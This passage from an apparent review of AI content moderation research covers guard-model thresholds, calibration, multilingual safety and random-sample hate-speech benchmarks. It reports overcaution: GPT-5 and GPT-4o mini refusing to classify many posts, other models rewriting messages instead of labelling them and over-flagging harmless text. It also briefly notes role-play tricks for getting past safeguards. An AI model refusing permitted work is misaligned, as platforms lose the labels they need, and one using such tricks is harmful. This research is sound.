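How readily Laya flagged content also depended on the task. When Mazzoni and Failla listed Facebook's 41 hate speech policies and asked which one a sentence broke, Laya flagged practically every sentence, harmful or not. Given Reddit comments and their communities' rules, it flagged about a quarter of both the comments that broke a rule and those that didn't. A threshold that suits one of these tasks would not work for the other.

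Mazzoni and Failla did not reset the thresholds, so the estimates for other thresholds depend on the shape of the curves. They did check whether requiring higher confidence would help. On Bluesky posts with precedents, 86.7% of Jev's decisions were right, rising to 94.3% when its confidence was at least 0.8, which covered 72% of the posts. For Laya, 66.0% were right overall but only 63.4% when its confidence was that high, so selecting its decisions by confidence would have been worse than selecting them at random.

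### Scores that bunch near 0 and 1

A threshold gives a platform real control only if the model's scores are spread out. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared a guard model from their company, Reflection, with seven others on English conversations with chatbots. Iris returns a score for each of 14 kinds of harm. For models that write a verdict, the researchers used the probability of the word that states it as the score. They set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% or 10% of safe requests. The table compares these settings with the models' default decisions, for which recall is calculated from the published F1 scores.

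| Model | Safe requests flagged by default | Recall by default | Recall at the 5% limit | Recall at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 11.6% | 91% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 87% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11.1% | 88% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.7% | 82% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 4.8% | 65% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

At its default threshold, DeepSeek's model was almost as good as Iris. Raising the threshold enough to cut its false positive rate from 8.6% to 5%, however, lowered its recall by about 40 percentage points. If the scores had followed smooth bell curves, recall would have fallen by only about 6 points. Many safe requests scored almost as close to 1 as the harmful ones, so a threshold high enough to exclude some of the safe requests also excluded a large share of the harmful ones.

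Bunched scores also make it hard to catch missed harm by lowering the threshold. If a model gives a threat a score of almost exactly 0, the threat sits among thousands of harmless posts with the same score. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 still misses it, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch it flags the harmless posts too.

With less reasoning, the share of harmful requests caught at the 5% limit rose to 55.1% for DeepSeek's model but fell sharply to 40.6% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B result is less certain because the two runs compared used different software.

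Iris's makers wrote the benchmark and trained Iris on the same 14-category policy that the test applies, while most of the other models received that policy in a prompt. These advantages make Iris's lead hard to interpret. They matter less for the fall in DeepSeek's recall, which comes from comparing the model with itself on the same requests.

### Calibration of guard models

Guard models often lack the calibrated probabilities that a cost-based threshold needs. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve sets of chatbot requests and replies. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If predictions made with 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the gap for that group is 15 points.

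The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4 points on requests, from WildGuard, and 11.4 on replies, from MD-Judge. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10 poor. Several models were overconfident, and most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%. A model could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On requests that attackers had disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 points.

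Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities without retraining the models. They used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to pull overconfident probabilities towards 0.5. This often reduced the calibration error, but it can't move a probability across 0.5, so at that threshold the model flags the same posts as before and its recall doesn't change. It also doesn't change how the posts rank, so it can't help a model that no longer detects the harm.

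Contextual calibration can change a guard's decisions. It gives the guard an empty message, here a single space, and treats the resulting label probabilities as the guard's built-in bias. For each real message, it then divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the empty message. WildGuard rated the empty message 99.5% safe, so calibration has the same effect as lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.005.

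Contextual calibration overcorrected WildGuard by a wide margin. The model's calibration error fell almost to zero on HarmBench, whose requests are all harmful, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most items are safe. For most of the other guards, the method reduced the average error on requests. With Llama Guard 3, it amounts to a threshold of about 0.1, close to the value at which that model did best on Southeast Asian material. That may be a coincidence, but testing a model with an empty message is easy. Liu and colleagues concluded that no single method fixed the problem.

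Newer models can also give inaccurate probabilities. In tests by Mazzoni and Failla, the probabilities for offensive HateXplain posts were off by an average of 33 points for Jev and 23 for Laya, or 50 for Laya when it had precedents. On a collection of tweets, the errors were smaller, at 15 points for Jev and 8 for Laya.

Good calibration would not guarantee equal recall across languages. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every prediction and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but none of its predictions would clear a threshold of 0.9. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the calibration error of OpenAI's model was within 1.8 points of its English value in every language, yet coverage was as much as 32 points lower than in English.

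### Setting a threshold from harmless text

A platform entering a new language usually has few examples of abuse in that language, but it can easily get harmless text. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, used this fact in a Meta translation system that covers 1,600 languages. They built a toxicity classifier, OmniTOX, to check whether the system adds insults that were not in the original, and they had to choose the score that counts as toxic in each language.

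The researchers ran OmniTOX on sentences that professionals had written to be inoffensive, then subtracted each language's average raw score to remove its general tendency to score high or low. They measured how much the adjusted score rose from each harmless sentence to its translation, and set a threshold for each language pair so that about 5% of these harmless translations exceeded it. To avoid flagging tiny changes, they also required a flagged translation to have a toxicity probability above 0.20. Languages without harmless sentences kept their raw scores, and pairs without their own threshold used a general one.

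The same procedure would suit moderation with little change. A platform would decide what share of harmless posts it is willing to flag by mistake, score harmless posts in each language, and set each language's threshold so that only that share scores above it. This would deal with problems like Perspective's inflated German scores, since the German threshold would be higher than the English one.

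A platform cannot measure recall from harmless posts alone, though. Suppose the platform in the earlier worked example uses harmless posts to adjust its threshold after the move, keeping its home false positive rate of 6.7%. In Case A, where all scores fell, this lowers the threshold by exactly the right amount and restores the old recall of 69%. In Case B, only the harmful posts scored lower, so the threshold stays the same and recall remains at 31%. The false positive rate would be 6.7% in both cases, so the platform could not use it to tell them apart.

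The difference could be large. Alastruey and colleagues tested OmniTOX on harmful examples in 30 languages and found AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.97, with an average of 0.86. If the scores for harmful and harmless text follow bell curves of equal width, a 5% false positive rate would give a recall of about 15% at the lowest AUROC, 45% at the average and 86% at the highest. The AUROC is unknown for the other 1,570 or so languages, so a threshold that meets the 5% limit there could catch most of the abuse or almost none of it.

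The harmless text also has to resemble what people post. Professionally written sentences contain little swearing between friends and few quoted insults, so a threshold that flags 5% of them would flag more than 5% of ordinary chat. Posts from the platform itself are better. If only 0.7% of them are harmful, the platform can treat a random sample as harmless without labelling it and still get the 5% threshold nearly right. But when harm is this rare, a 5% false positive rate is far too high for automatic removal. At a rate of 0.1%, an unlabelled sample no longer works, because harmful posts could easily make up most of the top 0.1% of scores. People would then have to label the highest-scoring posts, and the sample would need about 10,000 harmless posts for ten of them to lie above the threshold.

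### How many labels a new threshold needs

A threshold set from a small sample is unreliable. Yao and colleagues applied the same 5% rule to 150 English requests and to 83 of those requests, and got thresholds of 0.52 and 0.74. When they fitted thresholds on one half of the larger set and tested them on the other, the error rate exceeded 5% about half the time, as expected when a threshold is set right at the limit.

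A stricter method accepts a threshold only if the labels give 90% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5%. Even if the model makes no mistakes, this takes at least 45 confident answers, because a model with a true error rate of 5% would get 45 in a row right about one time in ten. With 83 labels per language, the method almost never found an acceptable threshold. With 300, it found one in 63% of attempts with Microsoft's model and 55% with Perplexity's. With 500, it succeeded in 87% and 78% of attempts with those models, but in only 18% with OpenAI's.

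In moderation, those labels would establish precision. About 100 harmful posts are enough to estimate recall to within roughly 10 points either way. If 0.7% of posts are harmful, finding 100 in a random sample means labelling about 14,000 posts in each language.

A platform can keep adjusting its thresholds using the labels that human reviewers produce every day. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) treats this as a problem of learning while acting. The system either removes each new post automatically or sends it to a person for review, and it learns only from the reviewed posts. Reviewing more posts helps it learn more but takes more labour.

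On most platforms, a post that scores low stays up without review. If abuse in a new dialect gets low scores, the model doesn't send it to reviewers, and the threshold will keep looking fine in the daily labels. User reports uncover some of these posts. To estimate how many there are, the platform has to send reviewers a random sample of the posts that its model did not flag.

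## Experiments on refusal, safety training and instructions

One explanation for missed harm is that safety training makes language models flag too little when they work as moderators. This claim covers three behaviours: a model may refuse to classify a post, flag harmless posts because they touch on a sensitive subject, or classify every post but need more evidence before flagging one. Over-flagging cannot explain missed harm, because a model that flags more readily catches more of it. Needing more evidence lowers recall, and so do refusals that a platform treats as "no flag".

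### Refusals to classify

Some models refuse much more often than others. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, asked nine general-purpose models whether each of 1,178 posts with a picture and text was hateful. GPT-5 refused to answer for 22% of the posts. GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and two Gemini models never refused, and three Qwen models refused for fewer than 1%.

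Language models had labelled each post's text and picture separately, and human annotators had labelled the combination, so the labels help show what triggered the refusals. GPT-5 refused about 41% of the posts whose text was labelled hateful by itself and 9% of the rest. It refused most often, for 44 of 66 posts, when the text and picture each looked hateful alone but were harmless together, for example because one mocked the other. When neither part looked hateful and the combination was harmless, it refused one post in 361.

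In total, GPT-5 refused 152 of the 462 hateful posts and 109 of the 716 harmless ones. Sun and colleagues left refusals out of their scores, which is reasonable for comparing how well models judge posts, but a platform has to either keep or remove every post. The table shows estimates of GPT-5's results under each way of counting refusals, assuming that refusals split between hateful and harmless posts as they did when the researchers also asked for the type of hate.

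| How refusals count | Recall | Precision | Harmless posts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 68% | 61% | 22% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| As "no flag" | 46% | 61% | 19% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| As a flag | 79% | 60% | 34% | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Recall ranges from 46% to 79%, while precision barely changes. A platform that left refused posts up and then checked only the removed ones would not notice the lower recall. Counting refusals as "no flag" also lowers d′, so GPT-5 would seem worse at recognising hate than it is on the posts it answers.

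Counting refusals as flags leaves d′ unchanged because GPT-5 refused hateful posts about twice as often as harmless ones, so a refusal is weak evidence of hate. It might be stronger evidence on a real platform, where most harmless posts resemble the ones that GPT-5 almost never refused, but one refusal in 361 such posts is too few to estimate that rate. Sending refused posts to human reviewers avoids having to choose how to count them, but the reviewers would have to check more than a fifth of a collection like this one.

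Sun and colleagues then recast the task as a trial. Qwen3-VL-Plus acted as prosecutor, listing the signs of hate in a post, and as defender, arguing against them, and GPT-5 gave the verdict. Refusals fell to 6.5%. With refusals counted as "no flag", recall rose from 46% to about 76%. Only part of that gain came from fewer refusals, since GPT-5 also caught 86% of the hateful posts it answered, up from 68%. Sun and colleagues think that weighing evidence triggers fewer safeguards than labelling the raw post. But GPT-5 also had Qwen3-VL-Plus's analysis, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new framing alone.

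Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, made the opposite choice about scoring. They gave GPT-4o mini memes from a public collection and got a usable result for 487. The model refused 144 of them, or 30%, and the researchers counted every refusal as "hateful", on the assumption that the filters respond to hateful content. On that count it flagged 113 of 125 hateful memes and 104 of 362 harmless ones, a recall of 90% and a precision of 52%. (The paper describes these counts as excluding refusals, but they add up to 487, so they must include them.)

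Only 73 of the 217 flags were actual verdicts. If a platform treated the refusals as "no flag", recall would be at most 58%, which would require all 73 verdicts to be right. If the verdicts were right only as often as the flags overall, recall would be about 30%. The model would then miss most of the hate, although the published figures suggest that it flags too much.

Selvanayagam and Kurti also looked for the cause of the refusals by sending each refused meme's picture without its text. The model refused half of the pictures, including a Pride parade, a stock photo of a man in a suit and a well-known meme of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. They attribute the other half of the refusals to the text, which in one case was a harmless line about India after independence. This inference is weaker, because the combination could have triggered a refusal when neither the picture nor the text would alone.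 They conclude that separate filters for pictures and text act before the model processes the two together. The experiment recorded only the model's replies, so it can't show whether a filter or the model's own training caused the refusals. A platform misses the post either way, but retraining the model would not help if a filter is at fault.

### Flagging sensitive subjects too readily

*Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) tested three models on implicit hate speech, which works by insinuation and stereotype instead of open insult. Two of them, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b, often labelled harmless posts as hateful. The paper treats this as a form of exaggerated safety, similar to over-refusal.

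Those models are now old, but later ones make related errors. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven moderation systems on the same material, which a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, describes as 1.3 million generated sentences, a minority of them neutral or positive. Some of the positive sentences praised a group while naming it with a slur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated these as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Whether flagging them is an error depends on the platform's rules, which may well ban slurs regardless of the rest of the sentence.

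Strong models still over-flag in the most recent test. Paschalides and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of HateXplain's merely offensive posts as hate, but reached a macro-F1 of 0.976 on the constructed sentences of HateCheck. The model classifies clear cases almost perfectly but separates rude from hateful posts differently than HateXplain's annotators do.

These studies don't isolate the effect of safety training, though it is a plausible cause of the errors. Laya, which is not a chatbot, labelled 46% of the offensive posts as hate. Annotators also disagree about where offence becomes hate, so some of the apparent errors are probably differences of opinion.

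A model can also need more evidence to flag hate against some groups than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) took hateful sentences from HateCheck and changed only the group they attacked, across seven protected groups. Four recent models had a balanced accuracy of 0.953 to 0.966 on the full test, but changing the group reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentence frames for Tencent's Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek's model, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. Hy4 missed attacks on some groups while flagging otherwise identical sentences about others. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) describes a similar pattern in hate speech classifiers, which wrongly flag African American English more often and miss more of the hate aimed at less represented groups. It attributes this largely to the training data, which could produce the effect without any safety training.

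### Opposite errors on the same tweets

If safety training pushed models toward the same kind of error, models with such training should make similar errors. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) gave the same tweets to three open 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, which differ in base model and later training. The tasks included labelling tweets as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. The d′ and c figures below are calculated from the published error rates.

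| Task | Model | Recall | Harmless tweets flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 27% | 3% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| | Mistral | 69% | 17% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| | Qwen | 74% | 18% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 68% | 24% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| | Mistral | 95% | 60% | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| | Qwen | 94% | 53% | 1.4 | −0.8 |

The three models were about equally good at telling the two kinds of tweet apart, and moderately good at best. They differed almost entirely in their criterion, c. On offensive language, Zephyr was conservative, as the claim about alignment predicts. With Mistral's criterion, it would have caught roughly 65% of the offensive tweets instead of 27%, and flagged about 19% of the others instead of 3%. Kang and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in guard models and called it a "conservative bias".

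On hate speech, though, Zephyr was close to neutral, and the other two models flagged more than half of the harmless tweets. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the task. Zephyr is not a conservative moderator in general, and a platform that tested it only on hate speech would not learn how it handles insults.

Zephyr's hate speech result also shows that a model can estimate the prevalence of hate speech correctly while misclassifying many tweets. It labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, exactly the true share, but missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones. The estimate was correct only because the two kinds of error happened to be equal in number.

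Kotte suggests that models may avoid labels that seem socially undesirable, or apply them too freely to avoid seeming permissive. Results from a third task fit the first explanation, avoidance. Of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but under every prompt all three models labeled only 28% to 44% as opposed and labeled many of the opposing tweets neutral. This task covers one topic on one platform, and Kotte rightly does not treat any of these results as a test of safety training, because the models differ in too many other ways.

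### What instructions and personas change

Experiments on instructions are easier to control because the model stays the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. One type instructed the model to answer directly where possible, another to refuse requests that might enable harm, and others to ask for clarification, rely on evidence or offer safe alternatives. Each type had a vague version, an explicit version, and a version that added what to do when in doubt. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured whether each model refused harmful requests and answered safe ones.

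The effect sizes are partial eta squared, the share of the variation that one factor explains once the contributions of the other factors are set aside. Prompt type had an effect size of 0.286 for the criterion (c) and 0.080 for d′. Prompt clarity had an effect size of 0.188 for the criterion and 0.014 for d′, and the d′ effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The models refused more readily as the instructions became more explicit, with c falling from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while d′ stayed near 2.4.

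These figures measure how consistent the effect was. Its size was modest. All 13 models refused more readily when told to refuse than when told to answer, but the average c differed by only 0.25. At a d′ of 2.4, that means refusing about 81% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. By comparison, c rose by 1 in the worked example where the model lost more than half its recall after a move. The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt, explaining over 90% of the variation in both d′ and c by the same measure.

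The experiment also does not yet apply directly to moderation, because it scored refusals. A model can recognise a harmful request and still give a harmless, useful answer, which counted here as not refusing. A small language model classified the replies without access to the requests, and on a sample of 105 replies from the three frontier models, its labels matched a human rater's 69% of the time. Those three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, compared with 850 for the other ten.

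Moderation labels seem to shift in a similar way, at least in one model. When Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in their trial, its recall on hateful posts fell from 94% to 86% and the share of harmless posts it flagged fell from 35% to 16%. Its d′ barely changed, from 2.0 to 2.1, while its c rose from −0.6 to about 0, so the trial mainly made it less likely to flag posts. For GPT-5, the trial raised d′ from 1.2 to 2.3 on the posts the model answered, but it answered different posts in the two conditions.

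Safety wording had no distinctive effect in Kotte's tests. One prompt told the models that they were responsible assistants committed to safety and under evaluation for their alignment with human values. All three labelled slightly fewer tweets as hate speech with this prompt. Mistral went from 75% to 70% and Qwen from 71% to 69%. A prompt that described the model as a plain text-classification function, with no mention of safety, lowered the share at least as much, to 68% for both. Asking the models to reason first cut Zephyr's misses on hate speech from 32% to 20% but slightly increased those of the other two. With samples of 500 tweets, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

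Platforms and researchers sometimes ask a model to judge posts as a particular kind of person, for instance to imitate the variety of human raters. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that such personas substantially changed which posts models labelled as hate speech. Personas disagreed with one another and with the correct labels, and they also shifted the probabilities behind the answers. A persona can therefore act as a hidden threshold, so two teams that use the same model and rules but describe the moderator differently may miss different posts.

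### Comparing models with and without safety training

Open models also circulate in "uncensored" versions with little or no safety training. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared these with safety-trained models on explicit and implicit hate speech, with the models adopting political personas. By a strict measure, the safety-trained models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. The safety-trained models also changed their judgements less when the persona changed. Both groups handled irony badly and were overconfident.

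The size of the gap needs care because it shrank from about 15 points to 5 between the paper's first version and its publication. In the first version, released in September 2025, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported 78.7% for the safety-trained models and the same 64.1% for the uncensored ones. They also credited the difference to safety alignment. In the published version they attribute it to the models as deployed, because an uncensored model may differ from a safety-trained one in more than its safety training.

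Even the smaller gap is some evidence against the idea that safety training makes models worse moderators. We can't tell from it whether such training makes them more conservative, because accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) comes nearer to a comparison of one model before and after training. It asked base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models to say whether a chatbot's message was harmful. The instruction-tuned models did consistently well, and IBM's granite-3.3-8B-instruct did best of the general-purpose ones, with an AUROC of 0.875 on BeaverTails and 0.861 on another set of chatbot replies. This at least shows that a model trained to follow instructions can still rank harmful messages above harmless ones. The comparison is limited here because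 the researchers tuned the prompts to get the best performance from each kind of model, which may hide a difference in criterion, and because instruction tuning teaches much besides safety.

Some of the models in that study gave no usable label because their developers had trained them to correct harmful messages. When asked whether a message was harmful, they wrote an improved version of it, and the researchers had to infer a verdict from how much the rewrite differed from the original. For a platform, the effect is similar to a refusal, since a model trained to respond to harm in one way may fail to report it.

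### What training does to knowledge a model already has

A moderation model that misses a threat may not have represented it internally, or may have represented it without using that information in its answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities in six open models and their post-trained versions. Post-training is all training after a model has learned to predict text, including training it to imitate example dialogues and to prefer better answers. None of the tasks involved moderation, but one was to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a German text.

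Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to test whether models distinguished the two kinds of text internally. The probes separated them well, but the models' answers did not. Post-training lowered the answers' d′, a measure of how well they separate the two kinds, by 0.34 on average. In the two models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training, the drop came while the model was learning from example dialogues, not in the later stage that rewards preferred answers.

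On a second task, post-training had the opposite effect. Several base models did poorly when asked whether negated statements were true, although probes could detect the truth from their internal activity almost perfectly. Post-training corrected the answers. It can therefore break or restore the link between what a model represents and what it answers, depending on the task.

A pilot study in the same paper shows why recall alone can't identify the problem. Four commercial models judged German chat messages, and each detected at most 16% of the AI-written ones, whatever the prompt. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones fairly reliably, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.34, well below chance, so it usually rated human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones. Lowering the threshold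 would therefore improve Claude Opus 4.6's results but make GPT-5.4-mini's worse.

Laubrock also fine-tuned one model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it began to judge AI texts as human and human texts as AI. A cue that worked in news pointed to the wrong answer in chat. If the same happened with harmful content, fine-tuning a moderation model on one platform could make it worse on another, and the loss would be in d′, so changing the threshold would not fix it.

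Laubrock told the models how common AI texts were in the collection and measured how much their answers changed. Base models adjusted too little, and most post-trained models adjusted too much. A platform that tells a post-trained model that only 1% of posts are harmful might therefore get a model that flags fewer posts than that rate justifies. None of these studies tested this with harmful posts, though it would be easy to test.

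### Refusal in other languages

If safety training taught models to recognise harm mainly in English, they should refuse fewer harmful requests in other languages and, when used as moderators, probably miss more harmful posts in those languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about refusals in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They sent 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages to models from five companies, at several settings, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent each request ten times because a single reply can be a fluke.

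OpenAI's models followed the expected pattern and tended to give unsafe replies most often in Swahili or Javanese. The pattern was reversed in 22 of the 61 configurations, which gave unsafe replies more often in English than in the languages with little training data. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. Grok gave an unsafe reply to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. With a second set of requests, the pattern was reversed in 22 of 53 configurations.

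Zhang and colleagues had another model check Grok's replies and found that only 2.2% showed incomprehension. That is too few to explain the reversal, even though a model can't help with a request it doesn't understand. In languages with less data, the same request more often produced a refusal on one attempt and an unsafe answer on the next.

Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in the gaps for individual requests, although a few serious mistranslations caused some of the largest gaps. The largest gaps clustered in requests about physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Zhang and colleagues found that a model that refuses one kind of harm usually refuses the others, which they attribute to a single shared mechanism. By their measure, the evidence for this was strong on the first set of requests and borderline on the second.

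*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tests separately how the language and the setting of harmful requests affect models' responses. It uses 1,235 requests about national security and public safety, in English and Korean. About half also have versions that replace American places and institutions with Korean ones, such as a Korean weapons test site instead of Groom Lake in Nevada. The models gave less harmful content in Korean, but moving the setting to Korea weakened this effect in some models.

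Most of the requests used tricks meant to get past a model's safeguards, such as role play. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and asked directly, commercial closed models were still slightly safer in Korean than in English, but open models became less safe in Korean. The models had therefore seemed safer in Korean partly because the tricks work less well in that language.

Neither study tested moderation or asked the models to label the requests. A chatbot may decline a request in Bengali for reasons unrelated to recognising harm, so its refusals may not show how well it would moderate. The results show that a move to a less-resourced language can make a model more or less likely to refuse, depending on the model, so a platform can't infer from one vendor's product how another's will behave.

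### The experiment that would decide it

To test whether safety training causes missed harm after a move, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training, on posts from at least two platforms and in at least two languages. The "before" model should already follow instructions, because a base model often needs worked examples before it will classify at all, and the examples alone can shift its criterion, as precedents did for Laya. This comparison is possible when developers release a version from every stage of training, as with the two models that Laubrock examined. Researchers would then report d′ and c for each collection, read the model's probabilities so that they can vary the threshold, and count refusals separately.

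Safety training can explain why recall falls when a model moves to a new platform only if it raises c more there than on the old one. A rise of 0.5 on every platform and in every language would make the model conservative everywhere, which would explain low recall in general but not the fall after the move. If d′ is already lower on the new platform before safety training, then the model fails to recognise the harm there and the training is not the cause.

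With 500 harmful and 500 harmless posts in each collection, a recall near 70% and a false positive rate near 7%, the standard error would be about 0.07 for the measured change in c and about 0.15 for the change in d′. This sample would be large enough to detect a shift in c as large as the one that system prompts caused in refusals, but a drop in d′ like the one Laubrock found on authorship would be barely detectable. The most important test compares the change on two platforms, which raises both standard errors by about 40%, so it would need around twice as many posts to keep the same standard errors.

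No published study seems to have done all of this. The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models used harm labels, but only on chatbot messages. Laubrock covers the stages of training and the move between kinds of text, but not harmful posts. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated d′ from c for refusals without changing the training. A first version of such a study would need fewer than ten thousand labelled posts, many of which are already in the datasets researchers have used to move classifiers between platforms.

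## Tests on random samples of real posts

Test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful posts than any feed, because researchers need enough of them to measure recall. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 934 of the 1,500 items are risky, even though it was built from a company's live traffic, and warns that this isn't the mix the system normally receives. Researchers can use a formula to adjust precision for prevalence, but only if the posts in the test resemble real ones.

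Researchers often build hate speech test sets by searching for known slurs rather than sampling posts at random. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that labelling only tweets with strong hate words inflates the prevalence of hate speech. This method also leaves out hate expressed in other words, which a model is more likely to miss, so recall measured on such a set will probably be higher than recall on real posts.

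In a random sample, every post has the same chance of selection, whether or not a keyword list, a model or a user would have flagged it. People then label every post in the sample. The drawback is that nearly all of the posts they label are harmless.

### Nigerian tweets

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, labelled 30,000 random tweets by users in Nigeria and found 49 hateful ones, or 0.16%. They had also collected training tweets by searching for hate-related words and the names of often-attacked groups. Of the hateful tweets found that way, 92.5% contained at least one of the search words, compared with 6% of those in the random sample. A test built from the search words would therefore have represented about one in sixteen of the hateful tweets that people posted.

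The study compared models by average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. A model that scores every hateful post above every harmless one gets 100%, and a model that orders posts at random gets roughly the prevalence of hateful posts, here 0.16%. Average precision covers all thresholds, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a low score.

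| Model | Held-back posts from its own training collection | Nigerian tweets that models scored highly | Random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T, trained on HateXplain | 84.2% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T, trained on Nigerian tweets | 79.0% | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| NaijaXLM-T, trained on Nigerian tweets | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| Perspective | | 60.2% | 4.3% |

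XLM-T is a language model built from tweets in many languages. After training on HateXplain, a set of American posts, it did only about four times better than random ordering at finding hate in a random sample of Nigerian tweets. The same model did about 140 times better than random after training on about 4,000 labelled Nigerian tweets. This is good evidence that the version trained on American posts was worse at recognising Nigerian hate, and changing its threshold would not have fixed that. One reason was that a common Hausa greeting contains a word spelled like an American antisemitic slur, so this version gave tweets with the greeting very high hate scores.

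Even NaijaXLM-T had no threshold at which precision and recall both exceeded 50%.

### A day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to more languages and countries in *HATEDAY*. They started with all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, which were collected roughly ten minutes after posting and so before most moderation. They dropped retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

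Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but agreement is easy when most tweets are plainly harmless. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 follow-up by largely the same team, measured agreement beyond chance and found it only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

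On average, 0.7% of the HateDay tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets that attacked no group were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available classifiers, Perspective, and two small general-purpose models. Average precision across models and settings was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on the functional tests of HateCheck. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country. High precision on balanced tests therefore doesn't carry over to a feed. For example, at a prevalence of 0.7%, GPT-4.1's precision of 94% on Balkan comments would fall to about 10% if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

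Much of the drop from 87.2% to 9.4% would happen even if the models ranked real tweets as well as they rank test sentences. If a model's scores for hateful and non-hateful posts followed bell curves with a d′ of 1.5, its average precision would be about 9% when 0.7% of posts were hateful and over 90% when 69% were, as in the English version of HateCheck. A platform using the models would still get the lower precision, but the drop alone is weak evidence that they recognise less hate in real tweets. The Nigerian experiment is stronger evidence of lost recognition because it compared two versions of one model on the same tweets.

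The best model for each language averaged 23.1% on the five European languages and 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Perspective was the best model for Turkish, at 6.5%, but doesn't officially support the language. English did poorly too, at 10.1%, although it has the most labelled data.

HateDay covers only text from one platform on one day. The Kenyan sample contains just 31 hateful tweets, so the best result on it, 9.1%, has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and platforms' private models may do better, especially since they can use a user's history and the surrounding conversation.

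The 2026 follow-up tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, on random tweets from the same day. The prompt defined hate speech and told the model not to count posts that were merely offensive. GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision. Its main error was flagging tweets that were not hateful, which is hard to avoid when only 0.29% of tweets are hateful.

### Which hate the models miss

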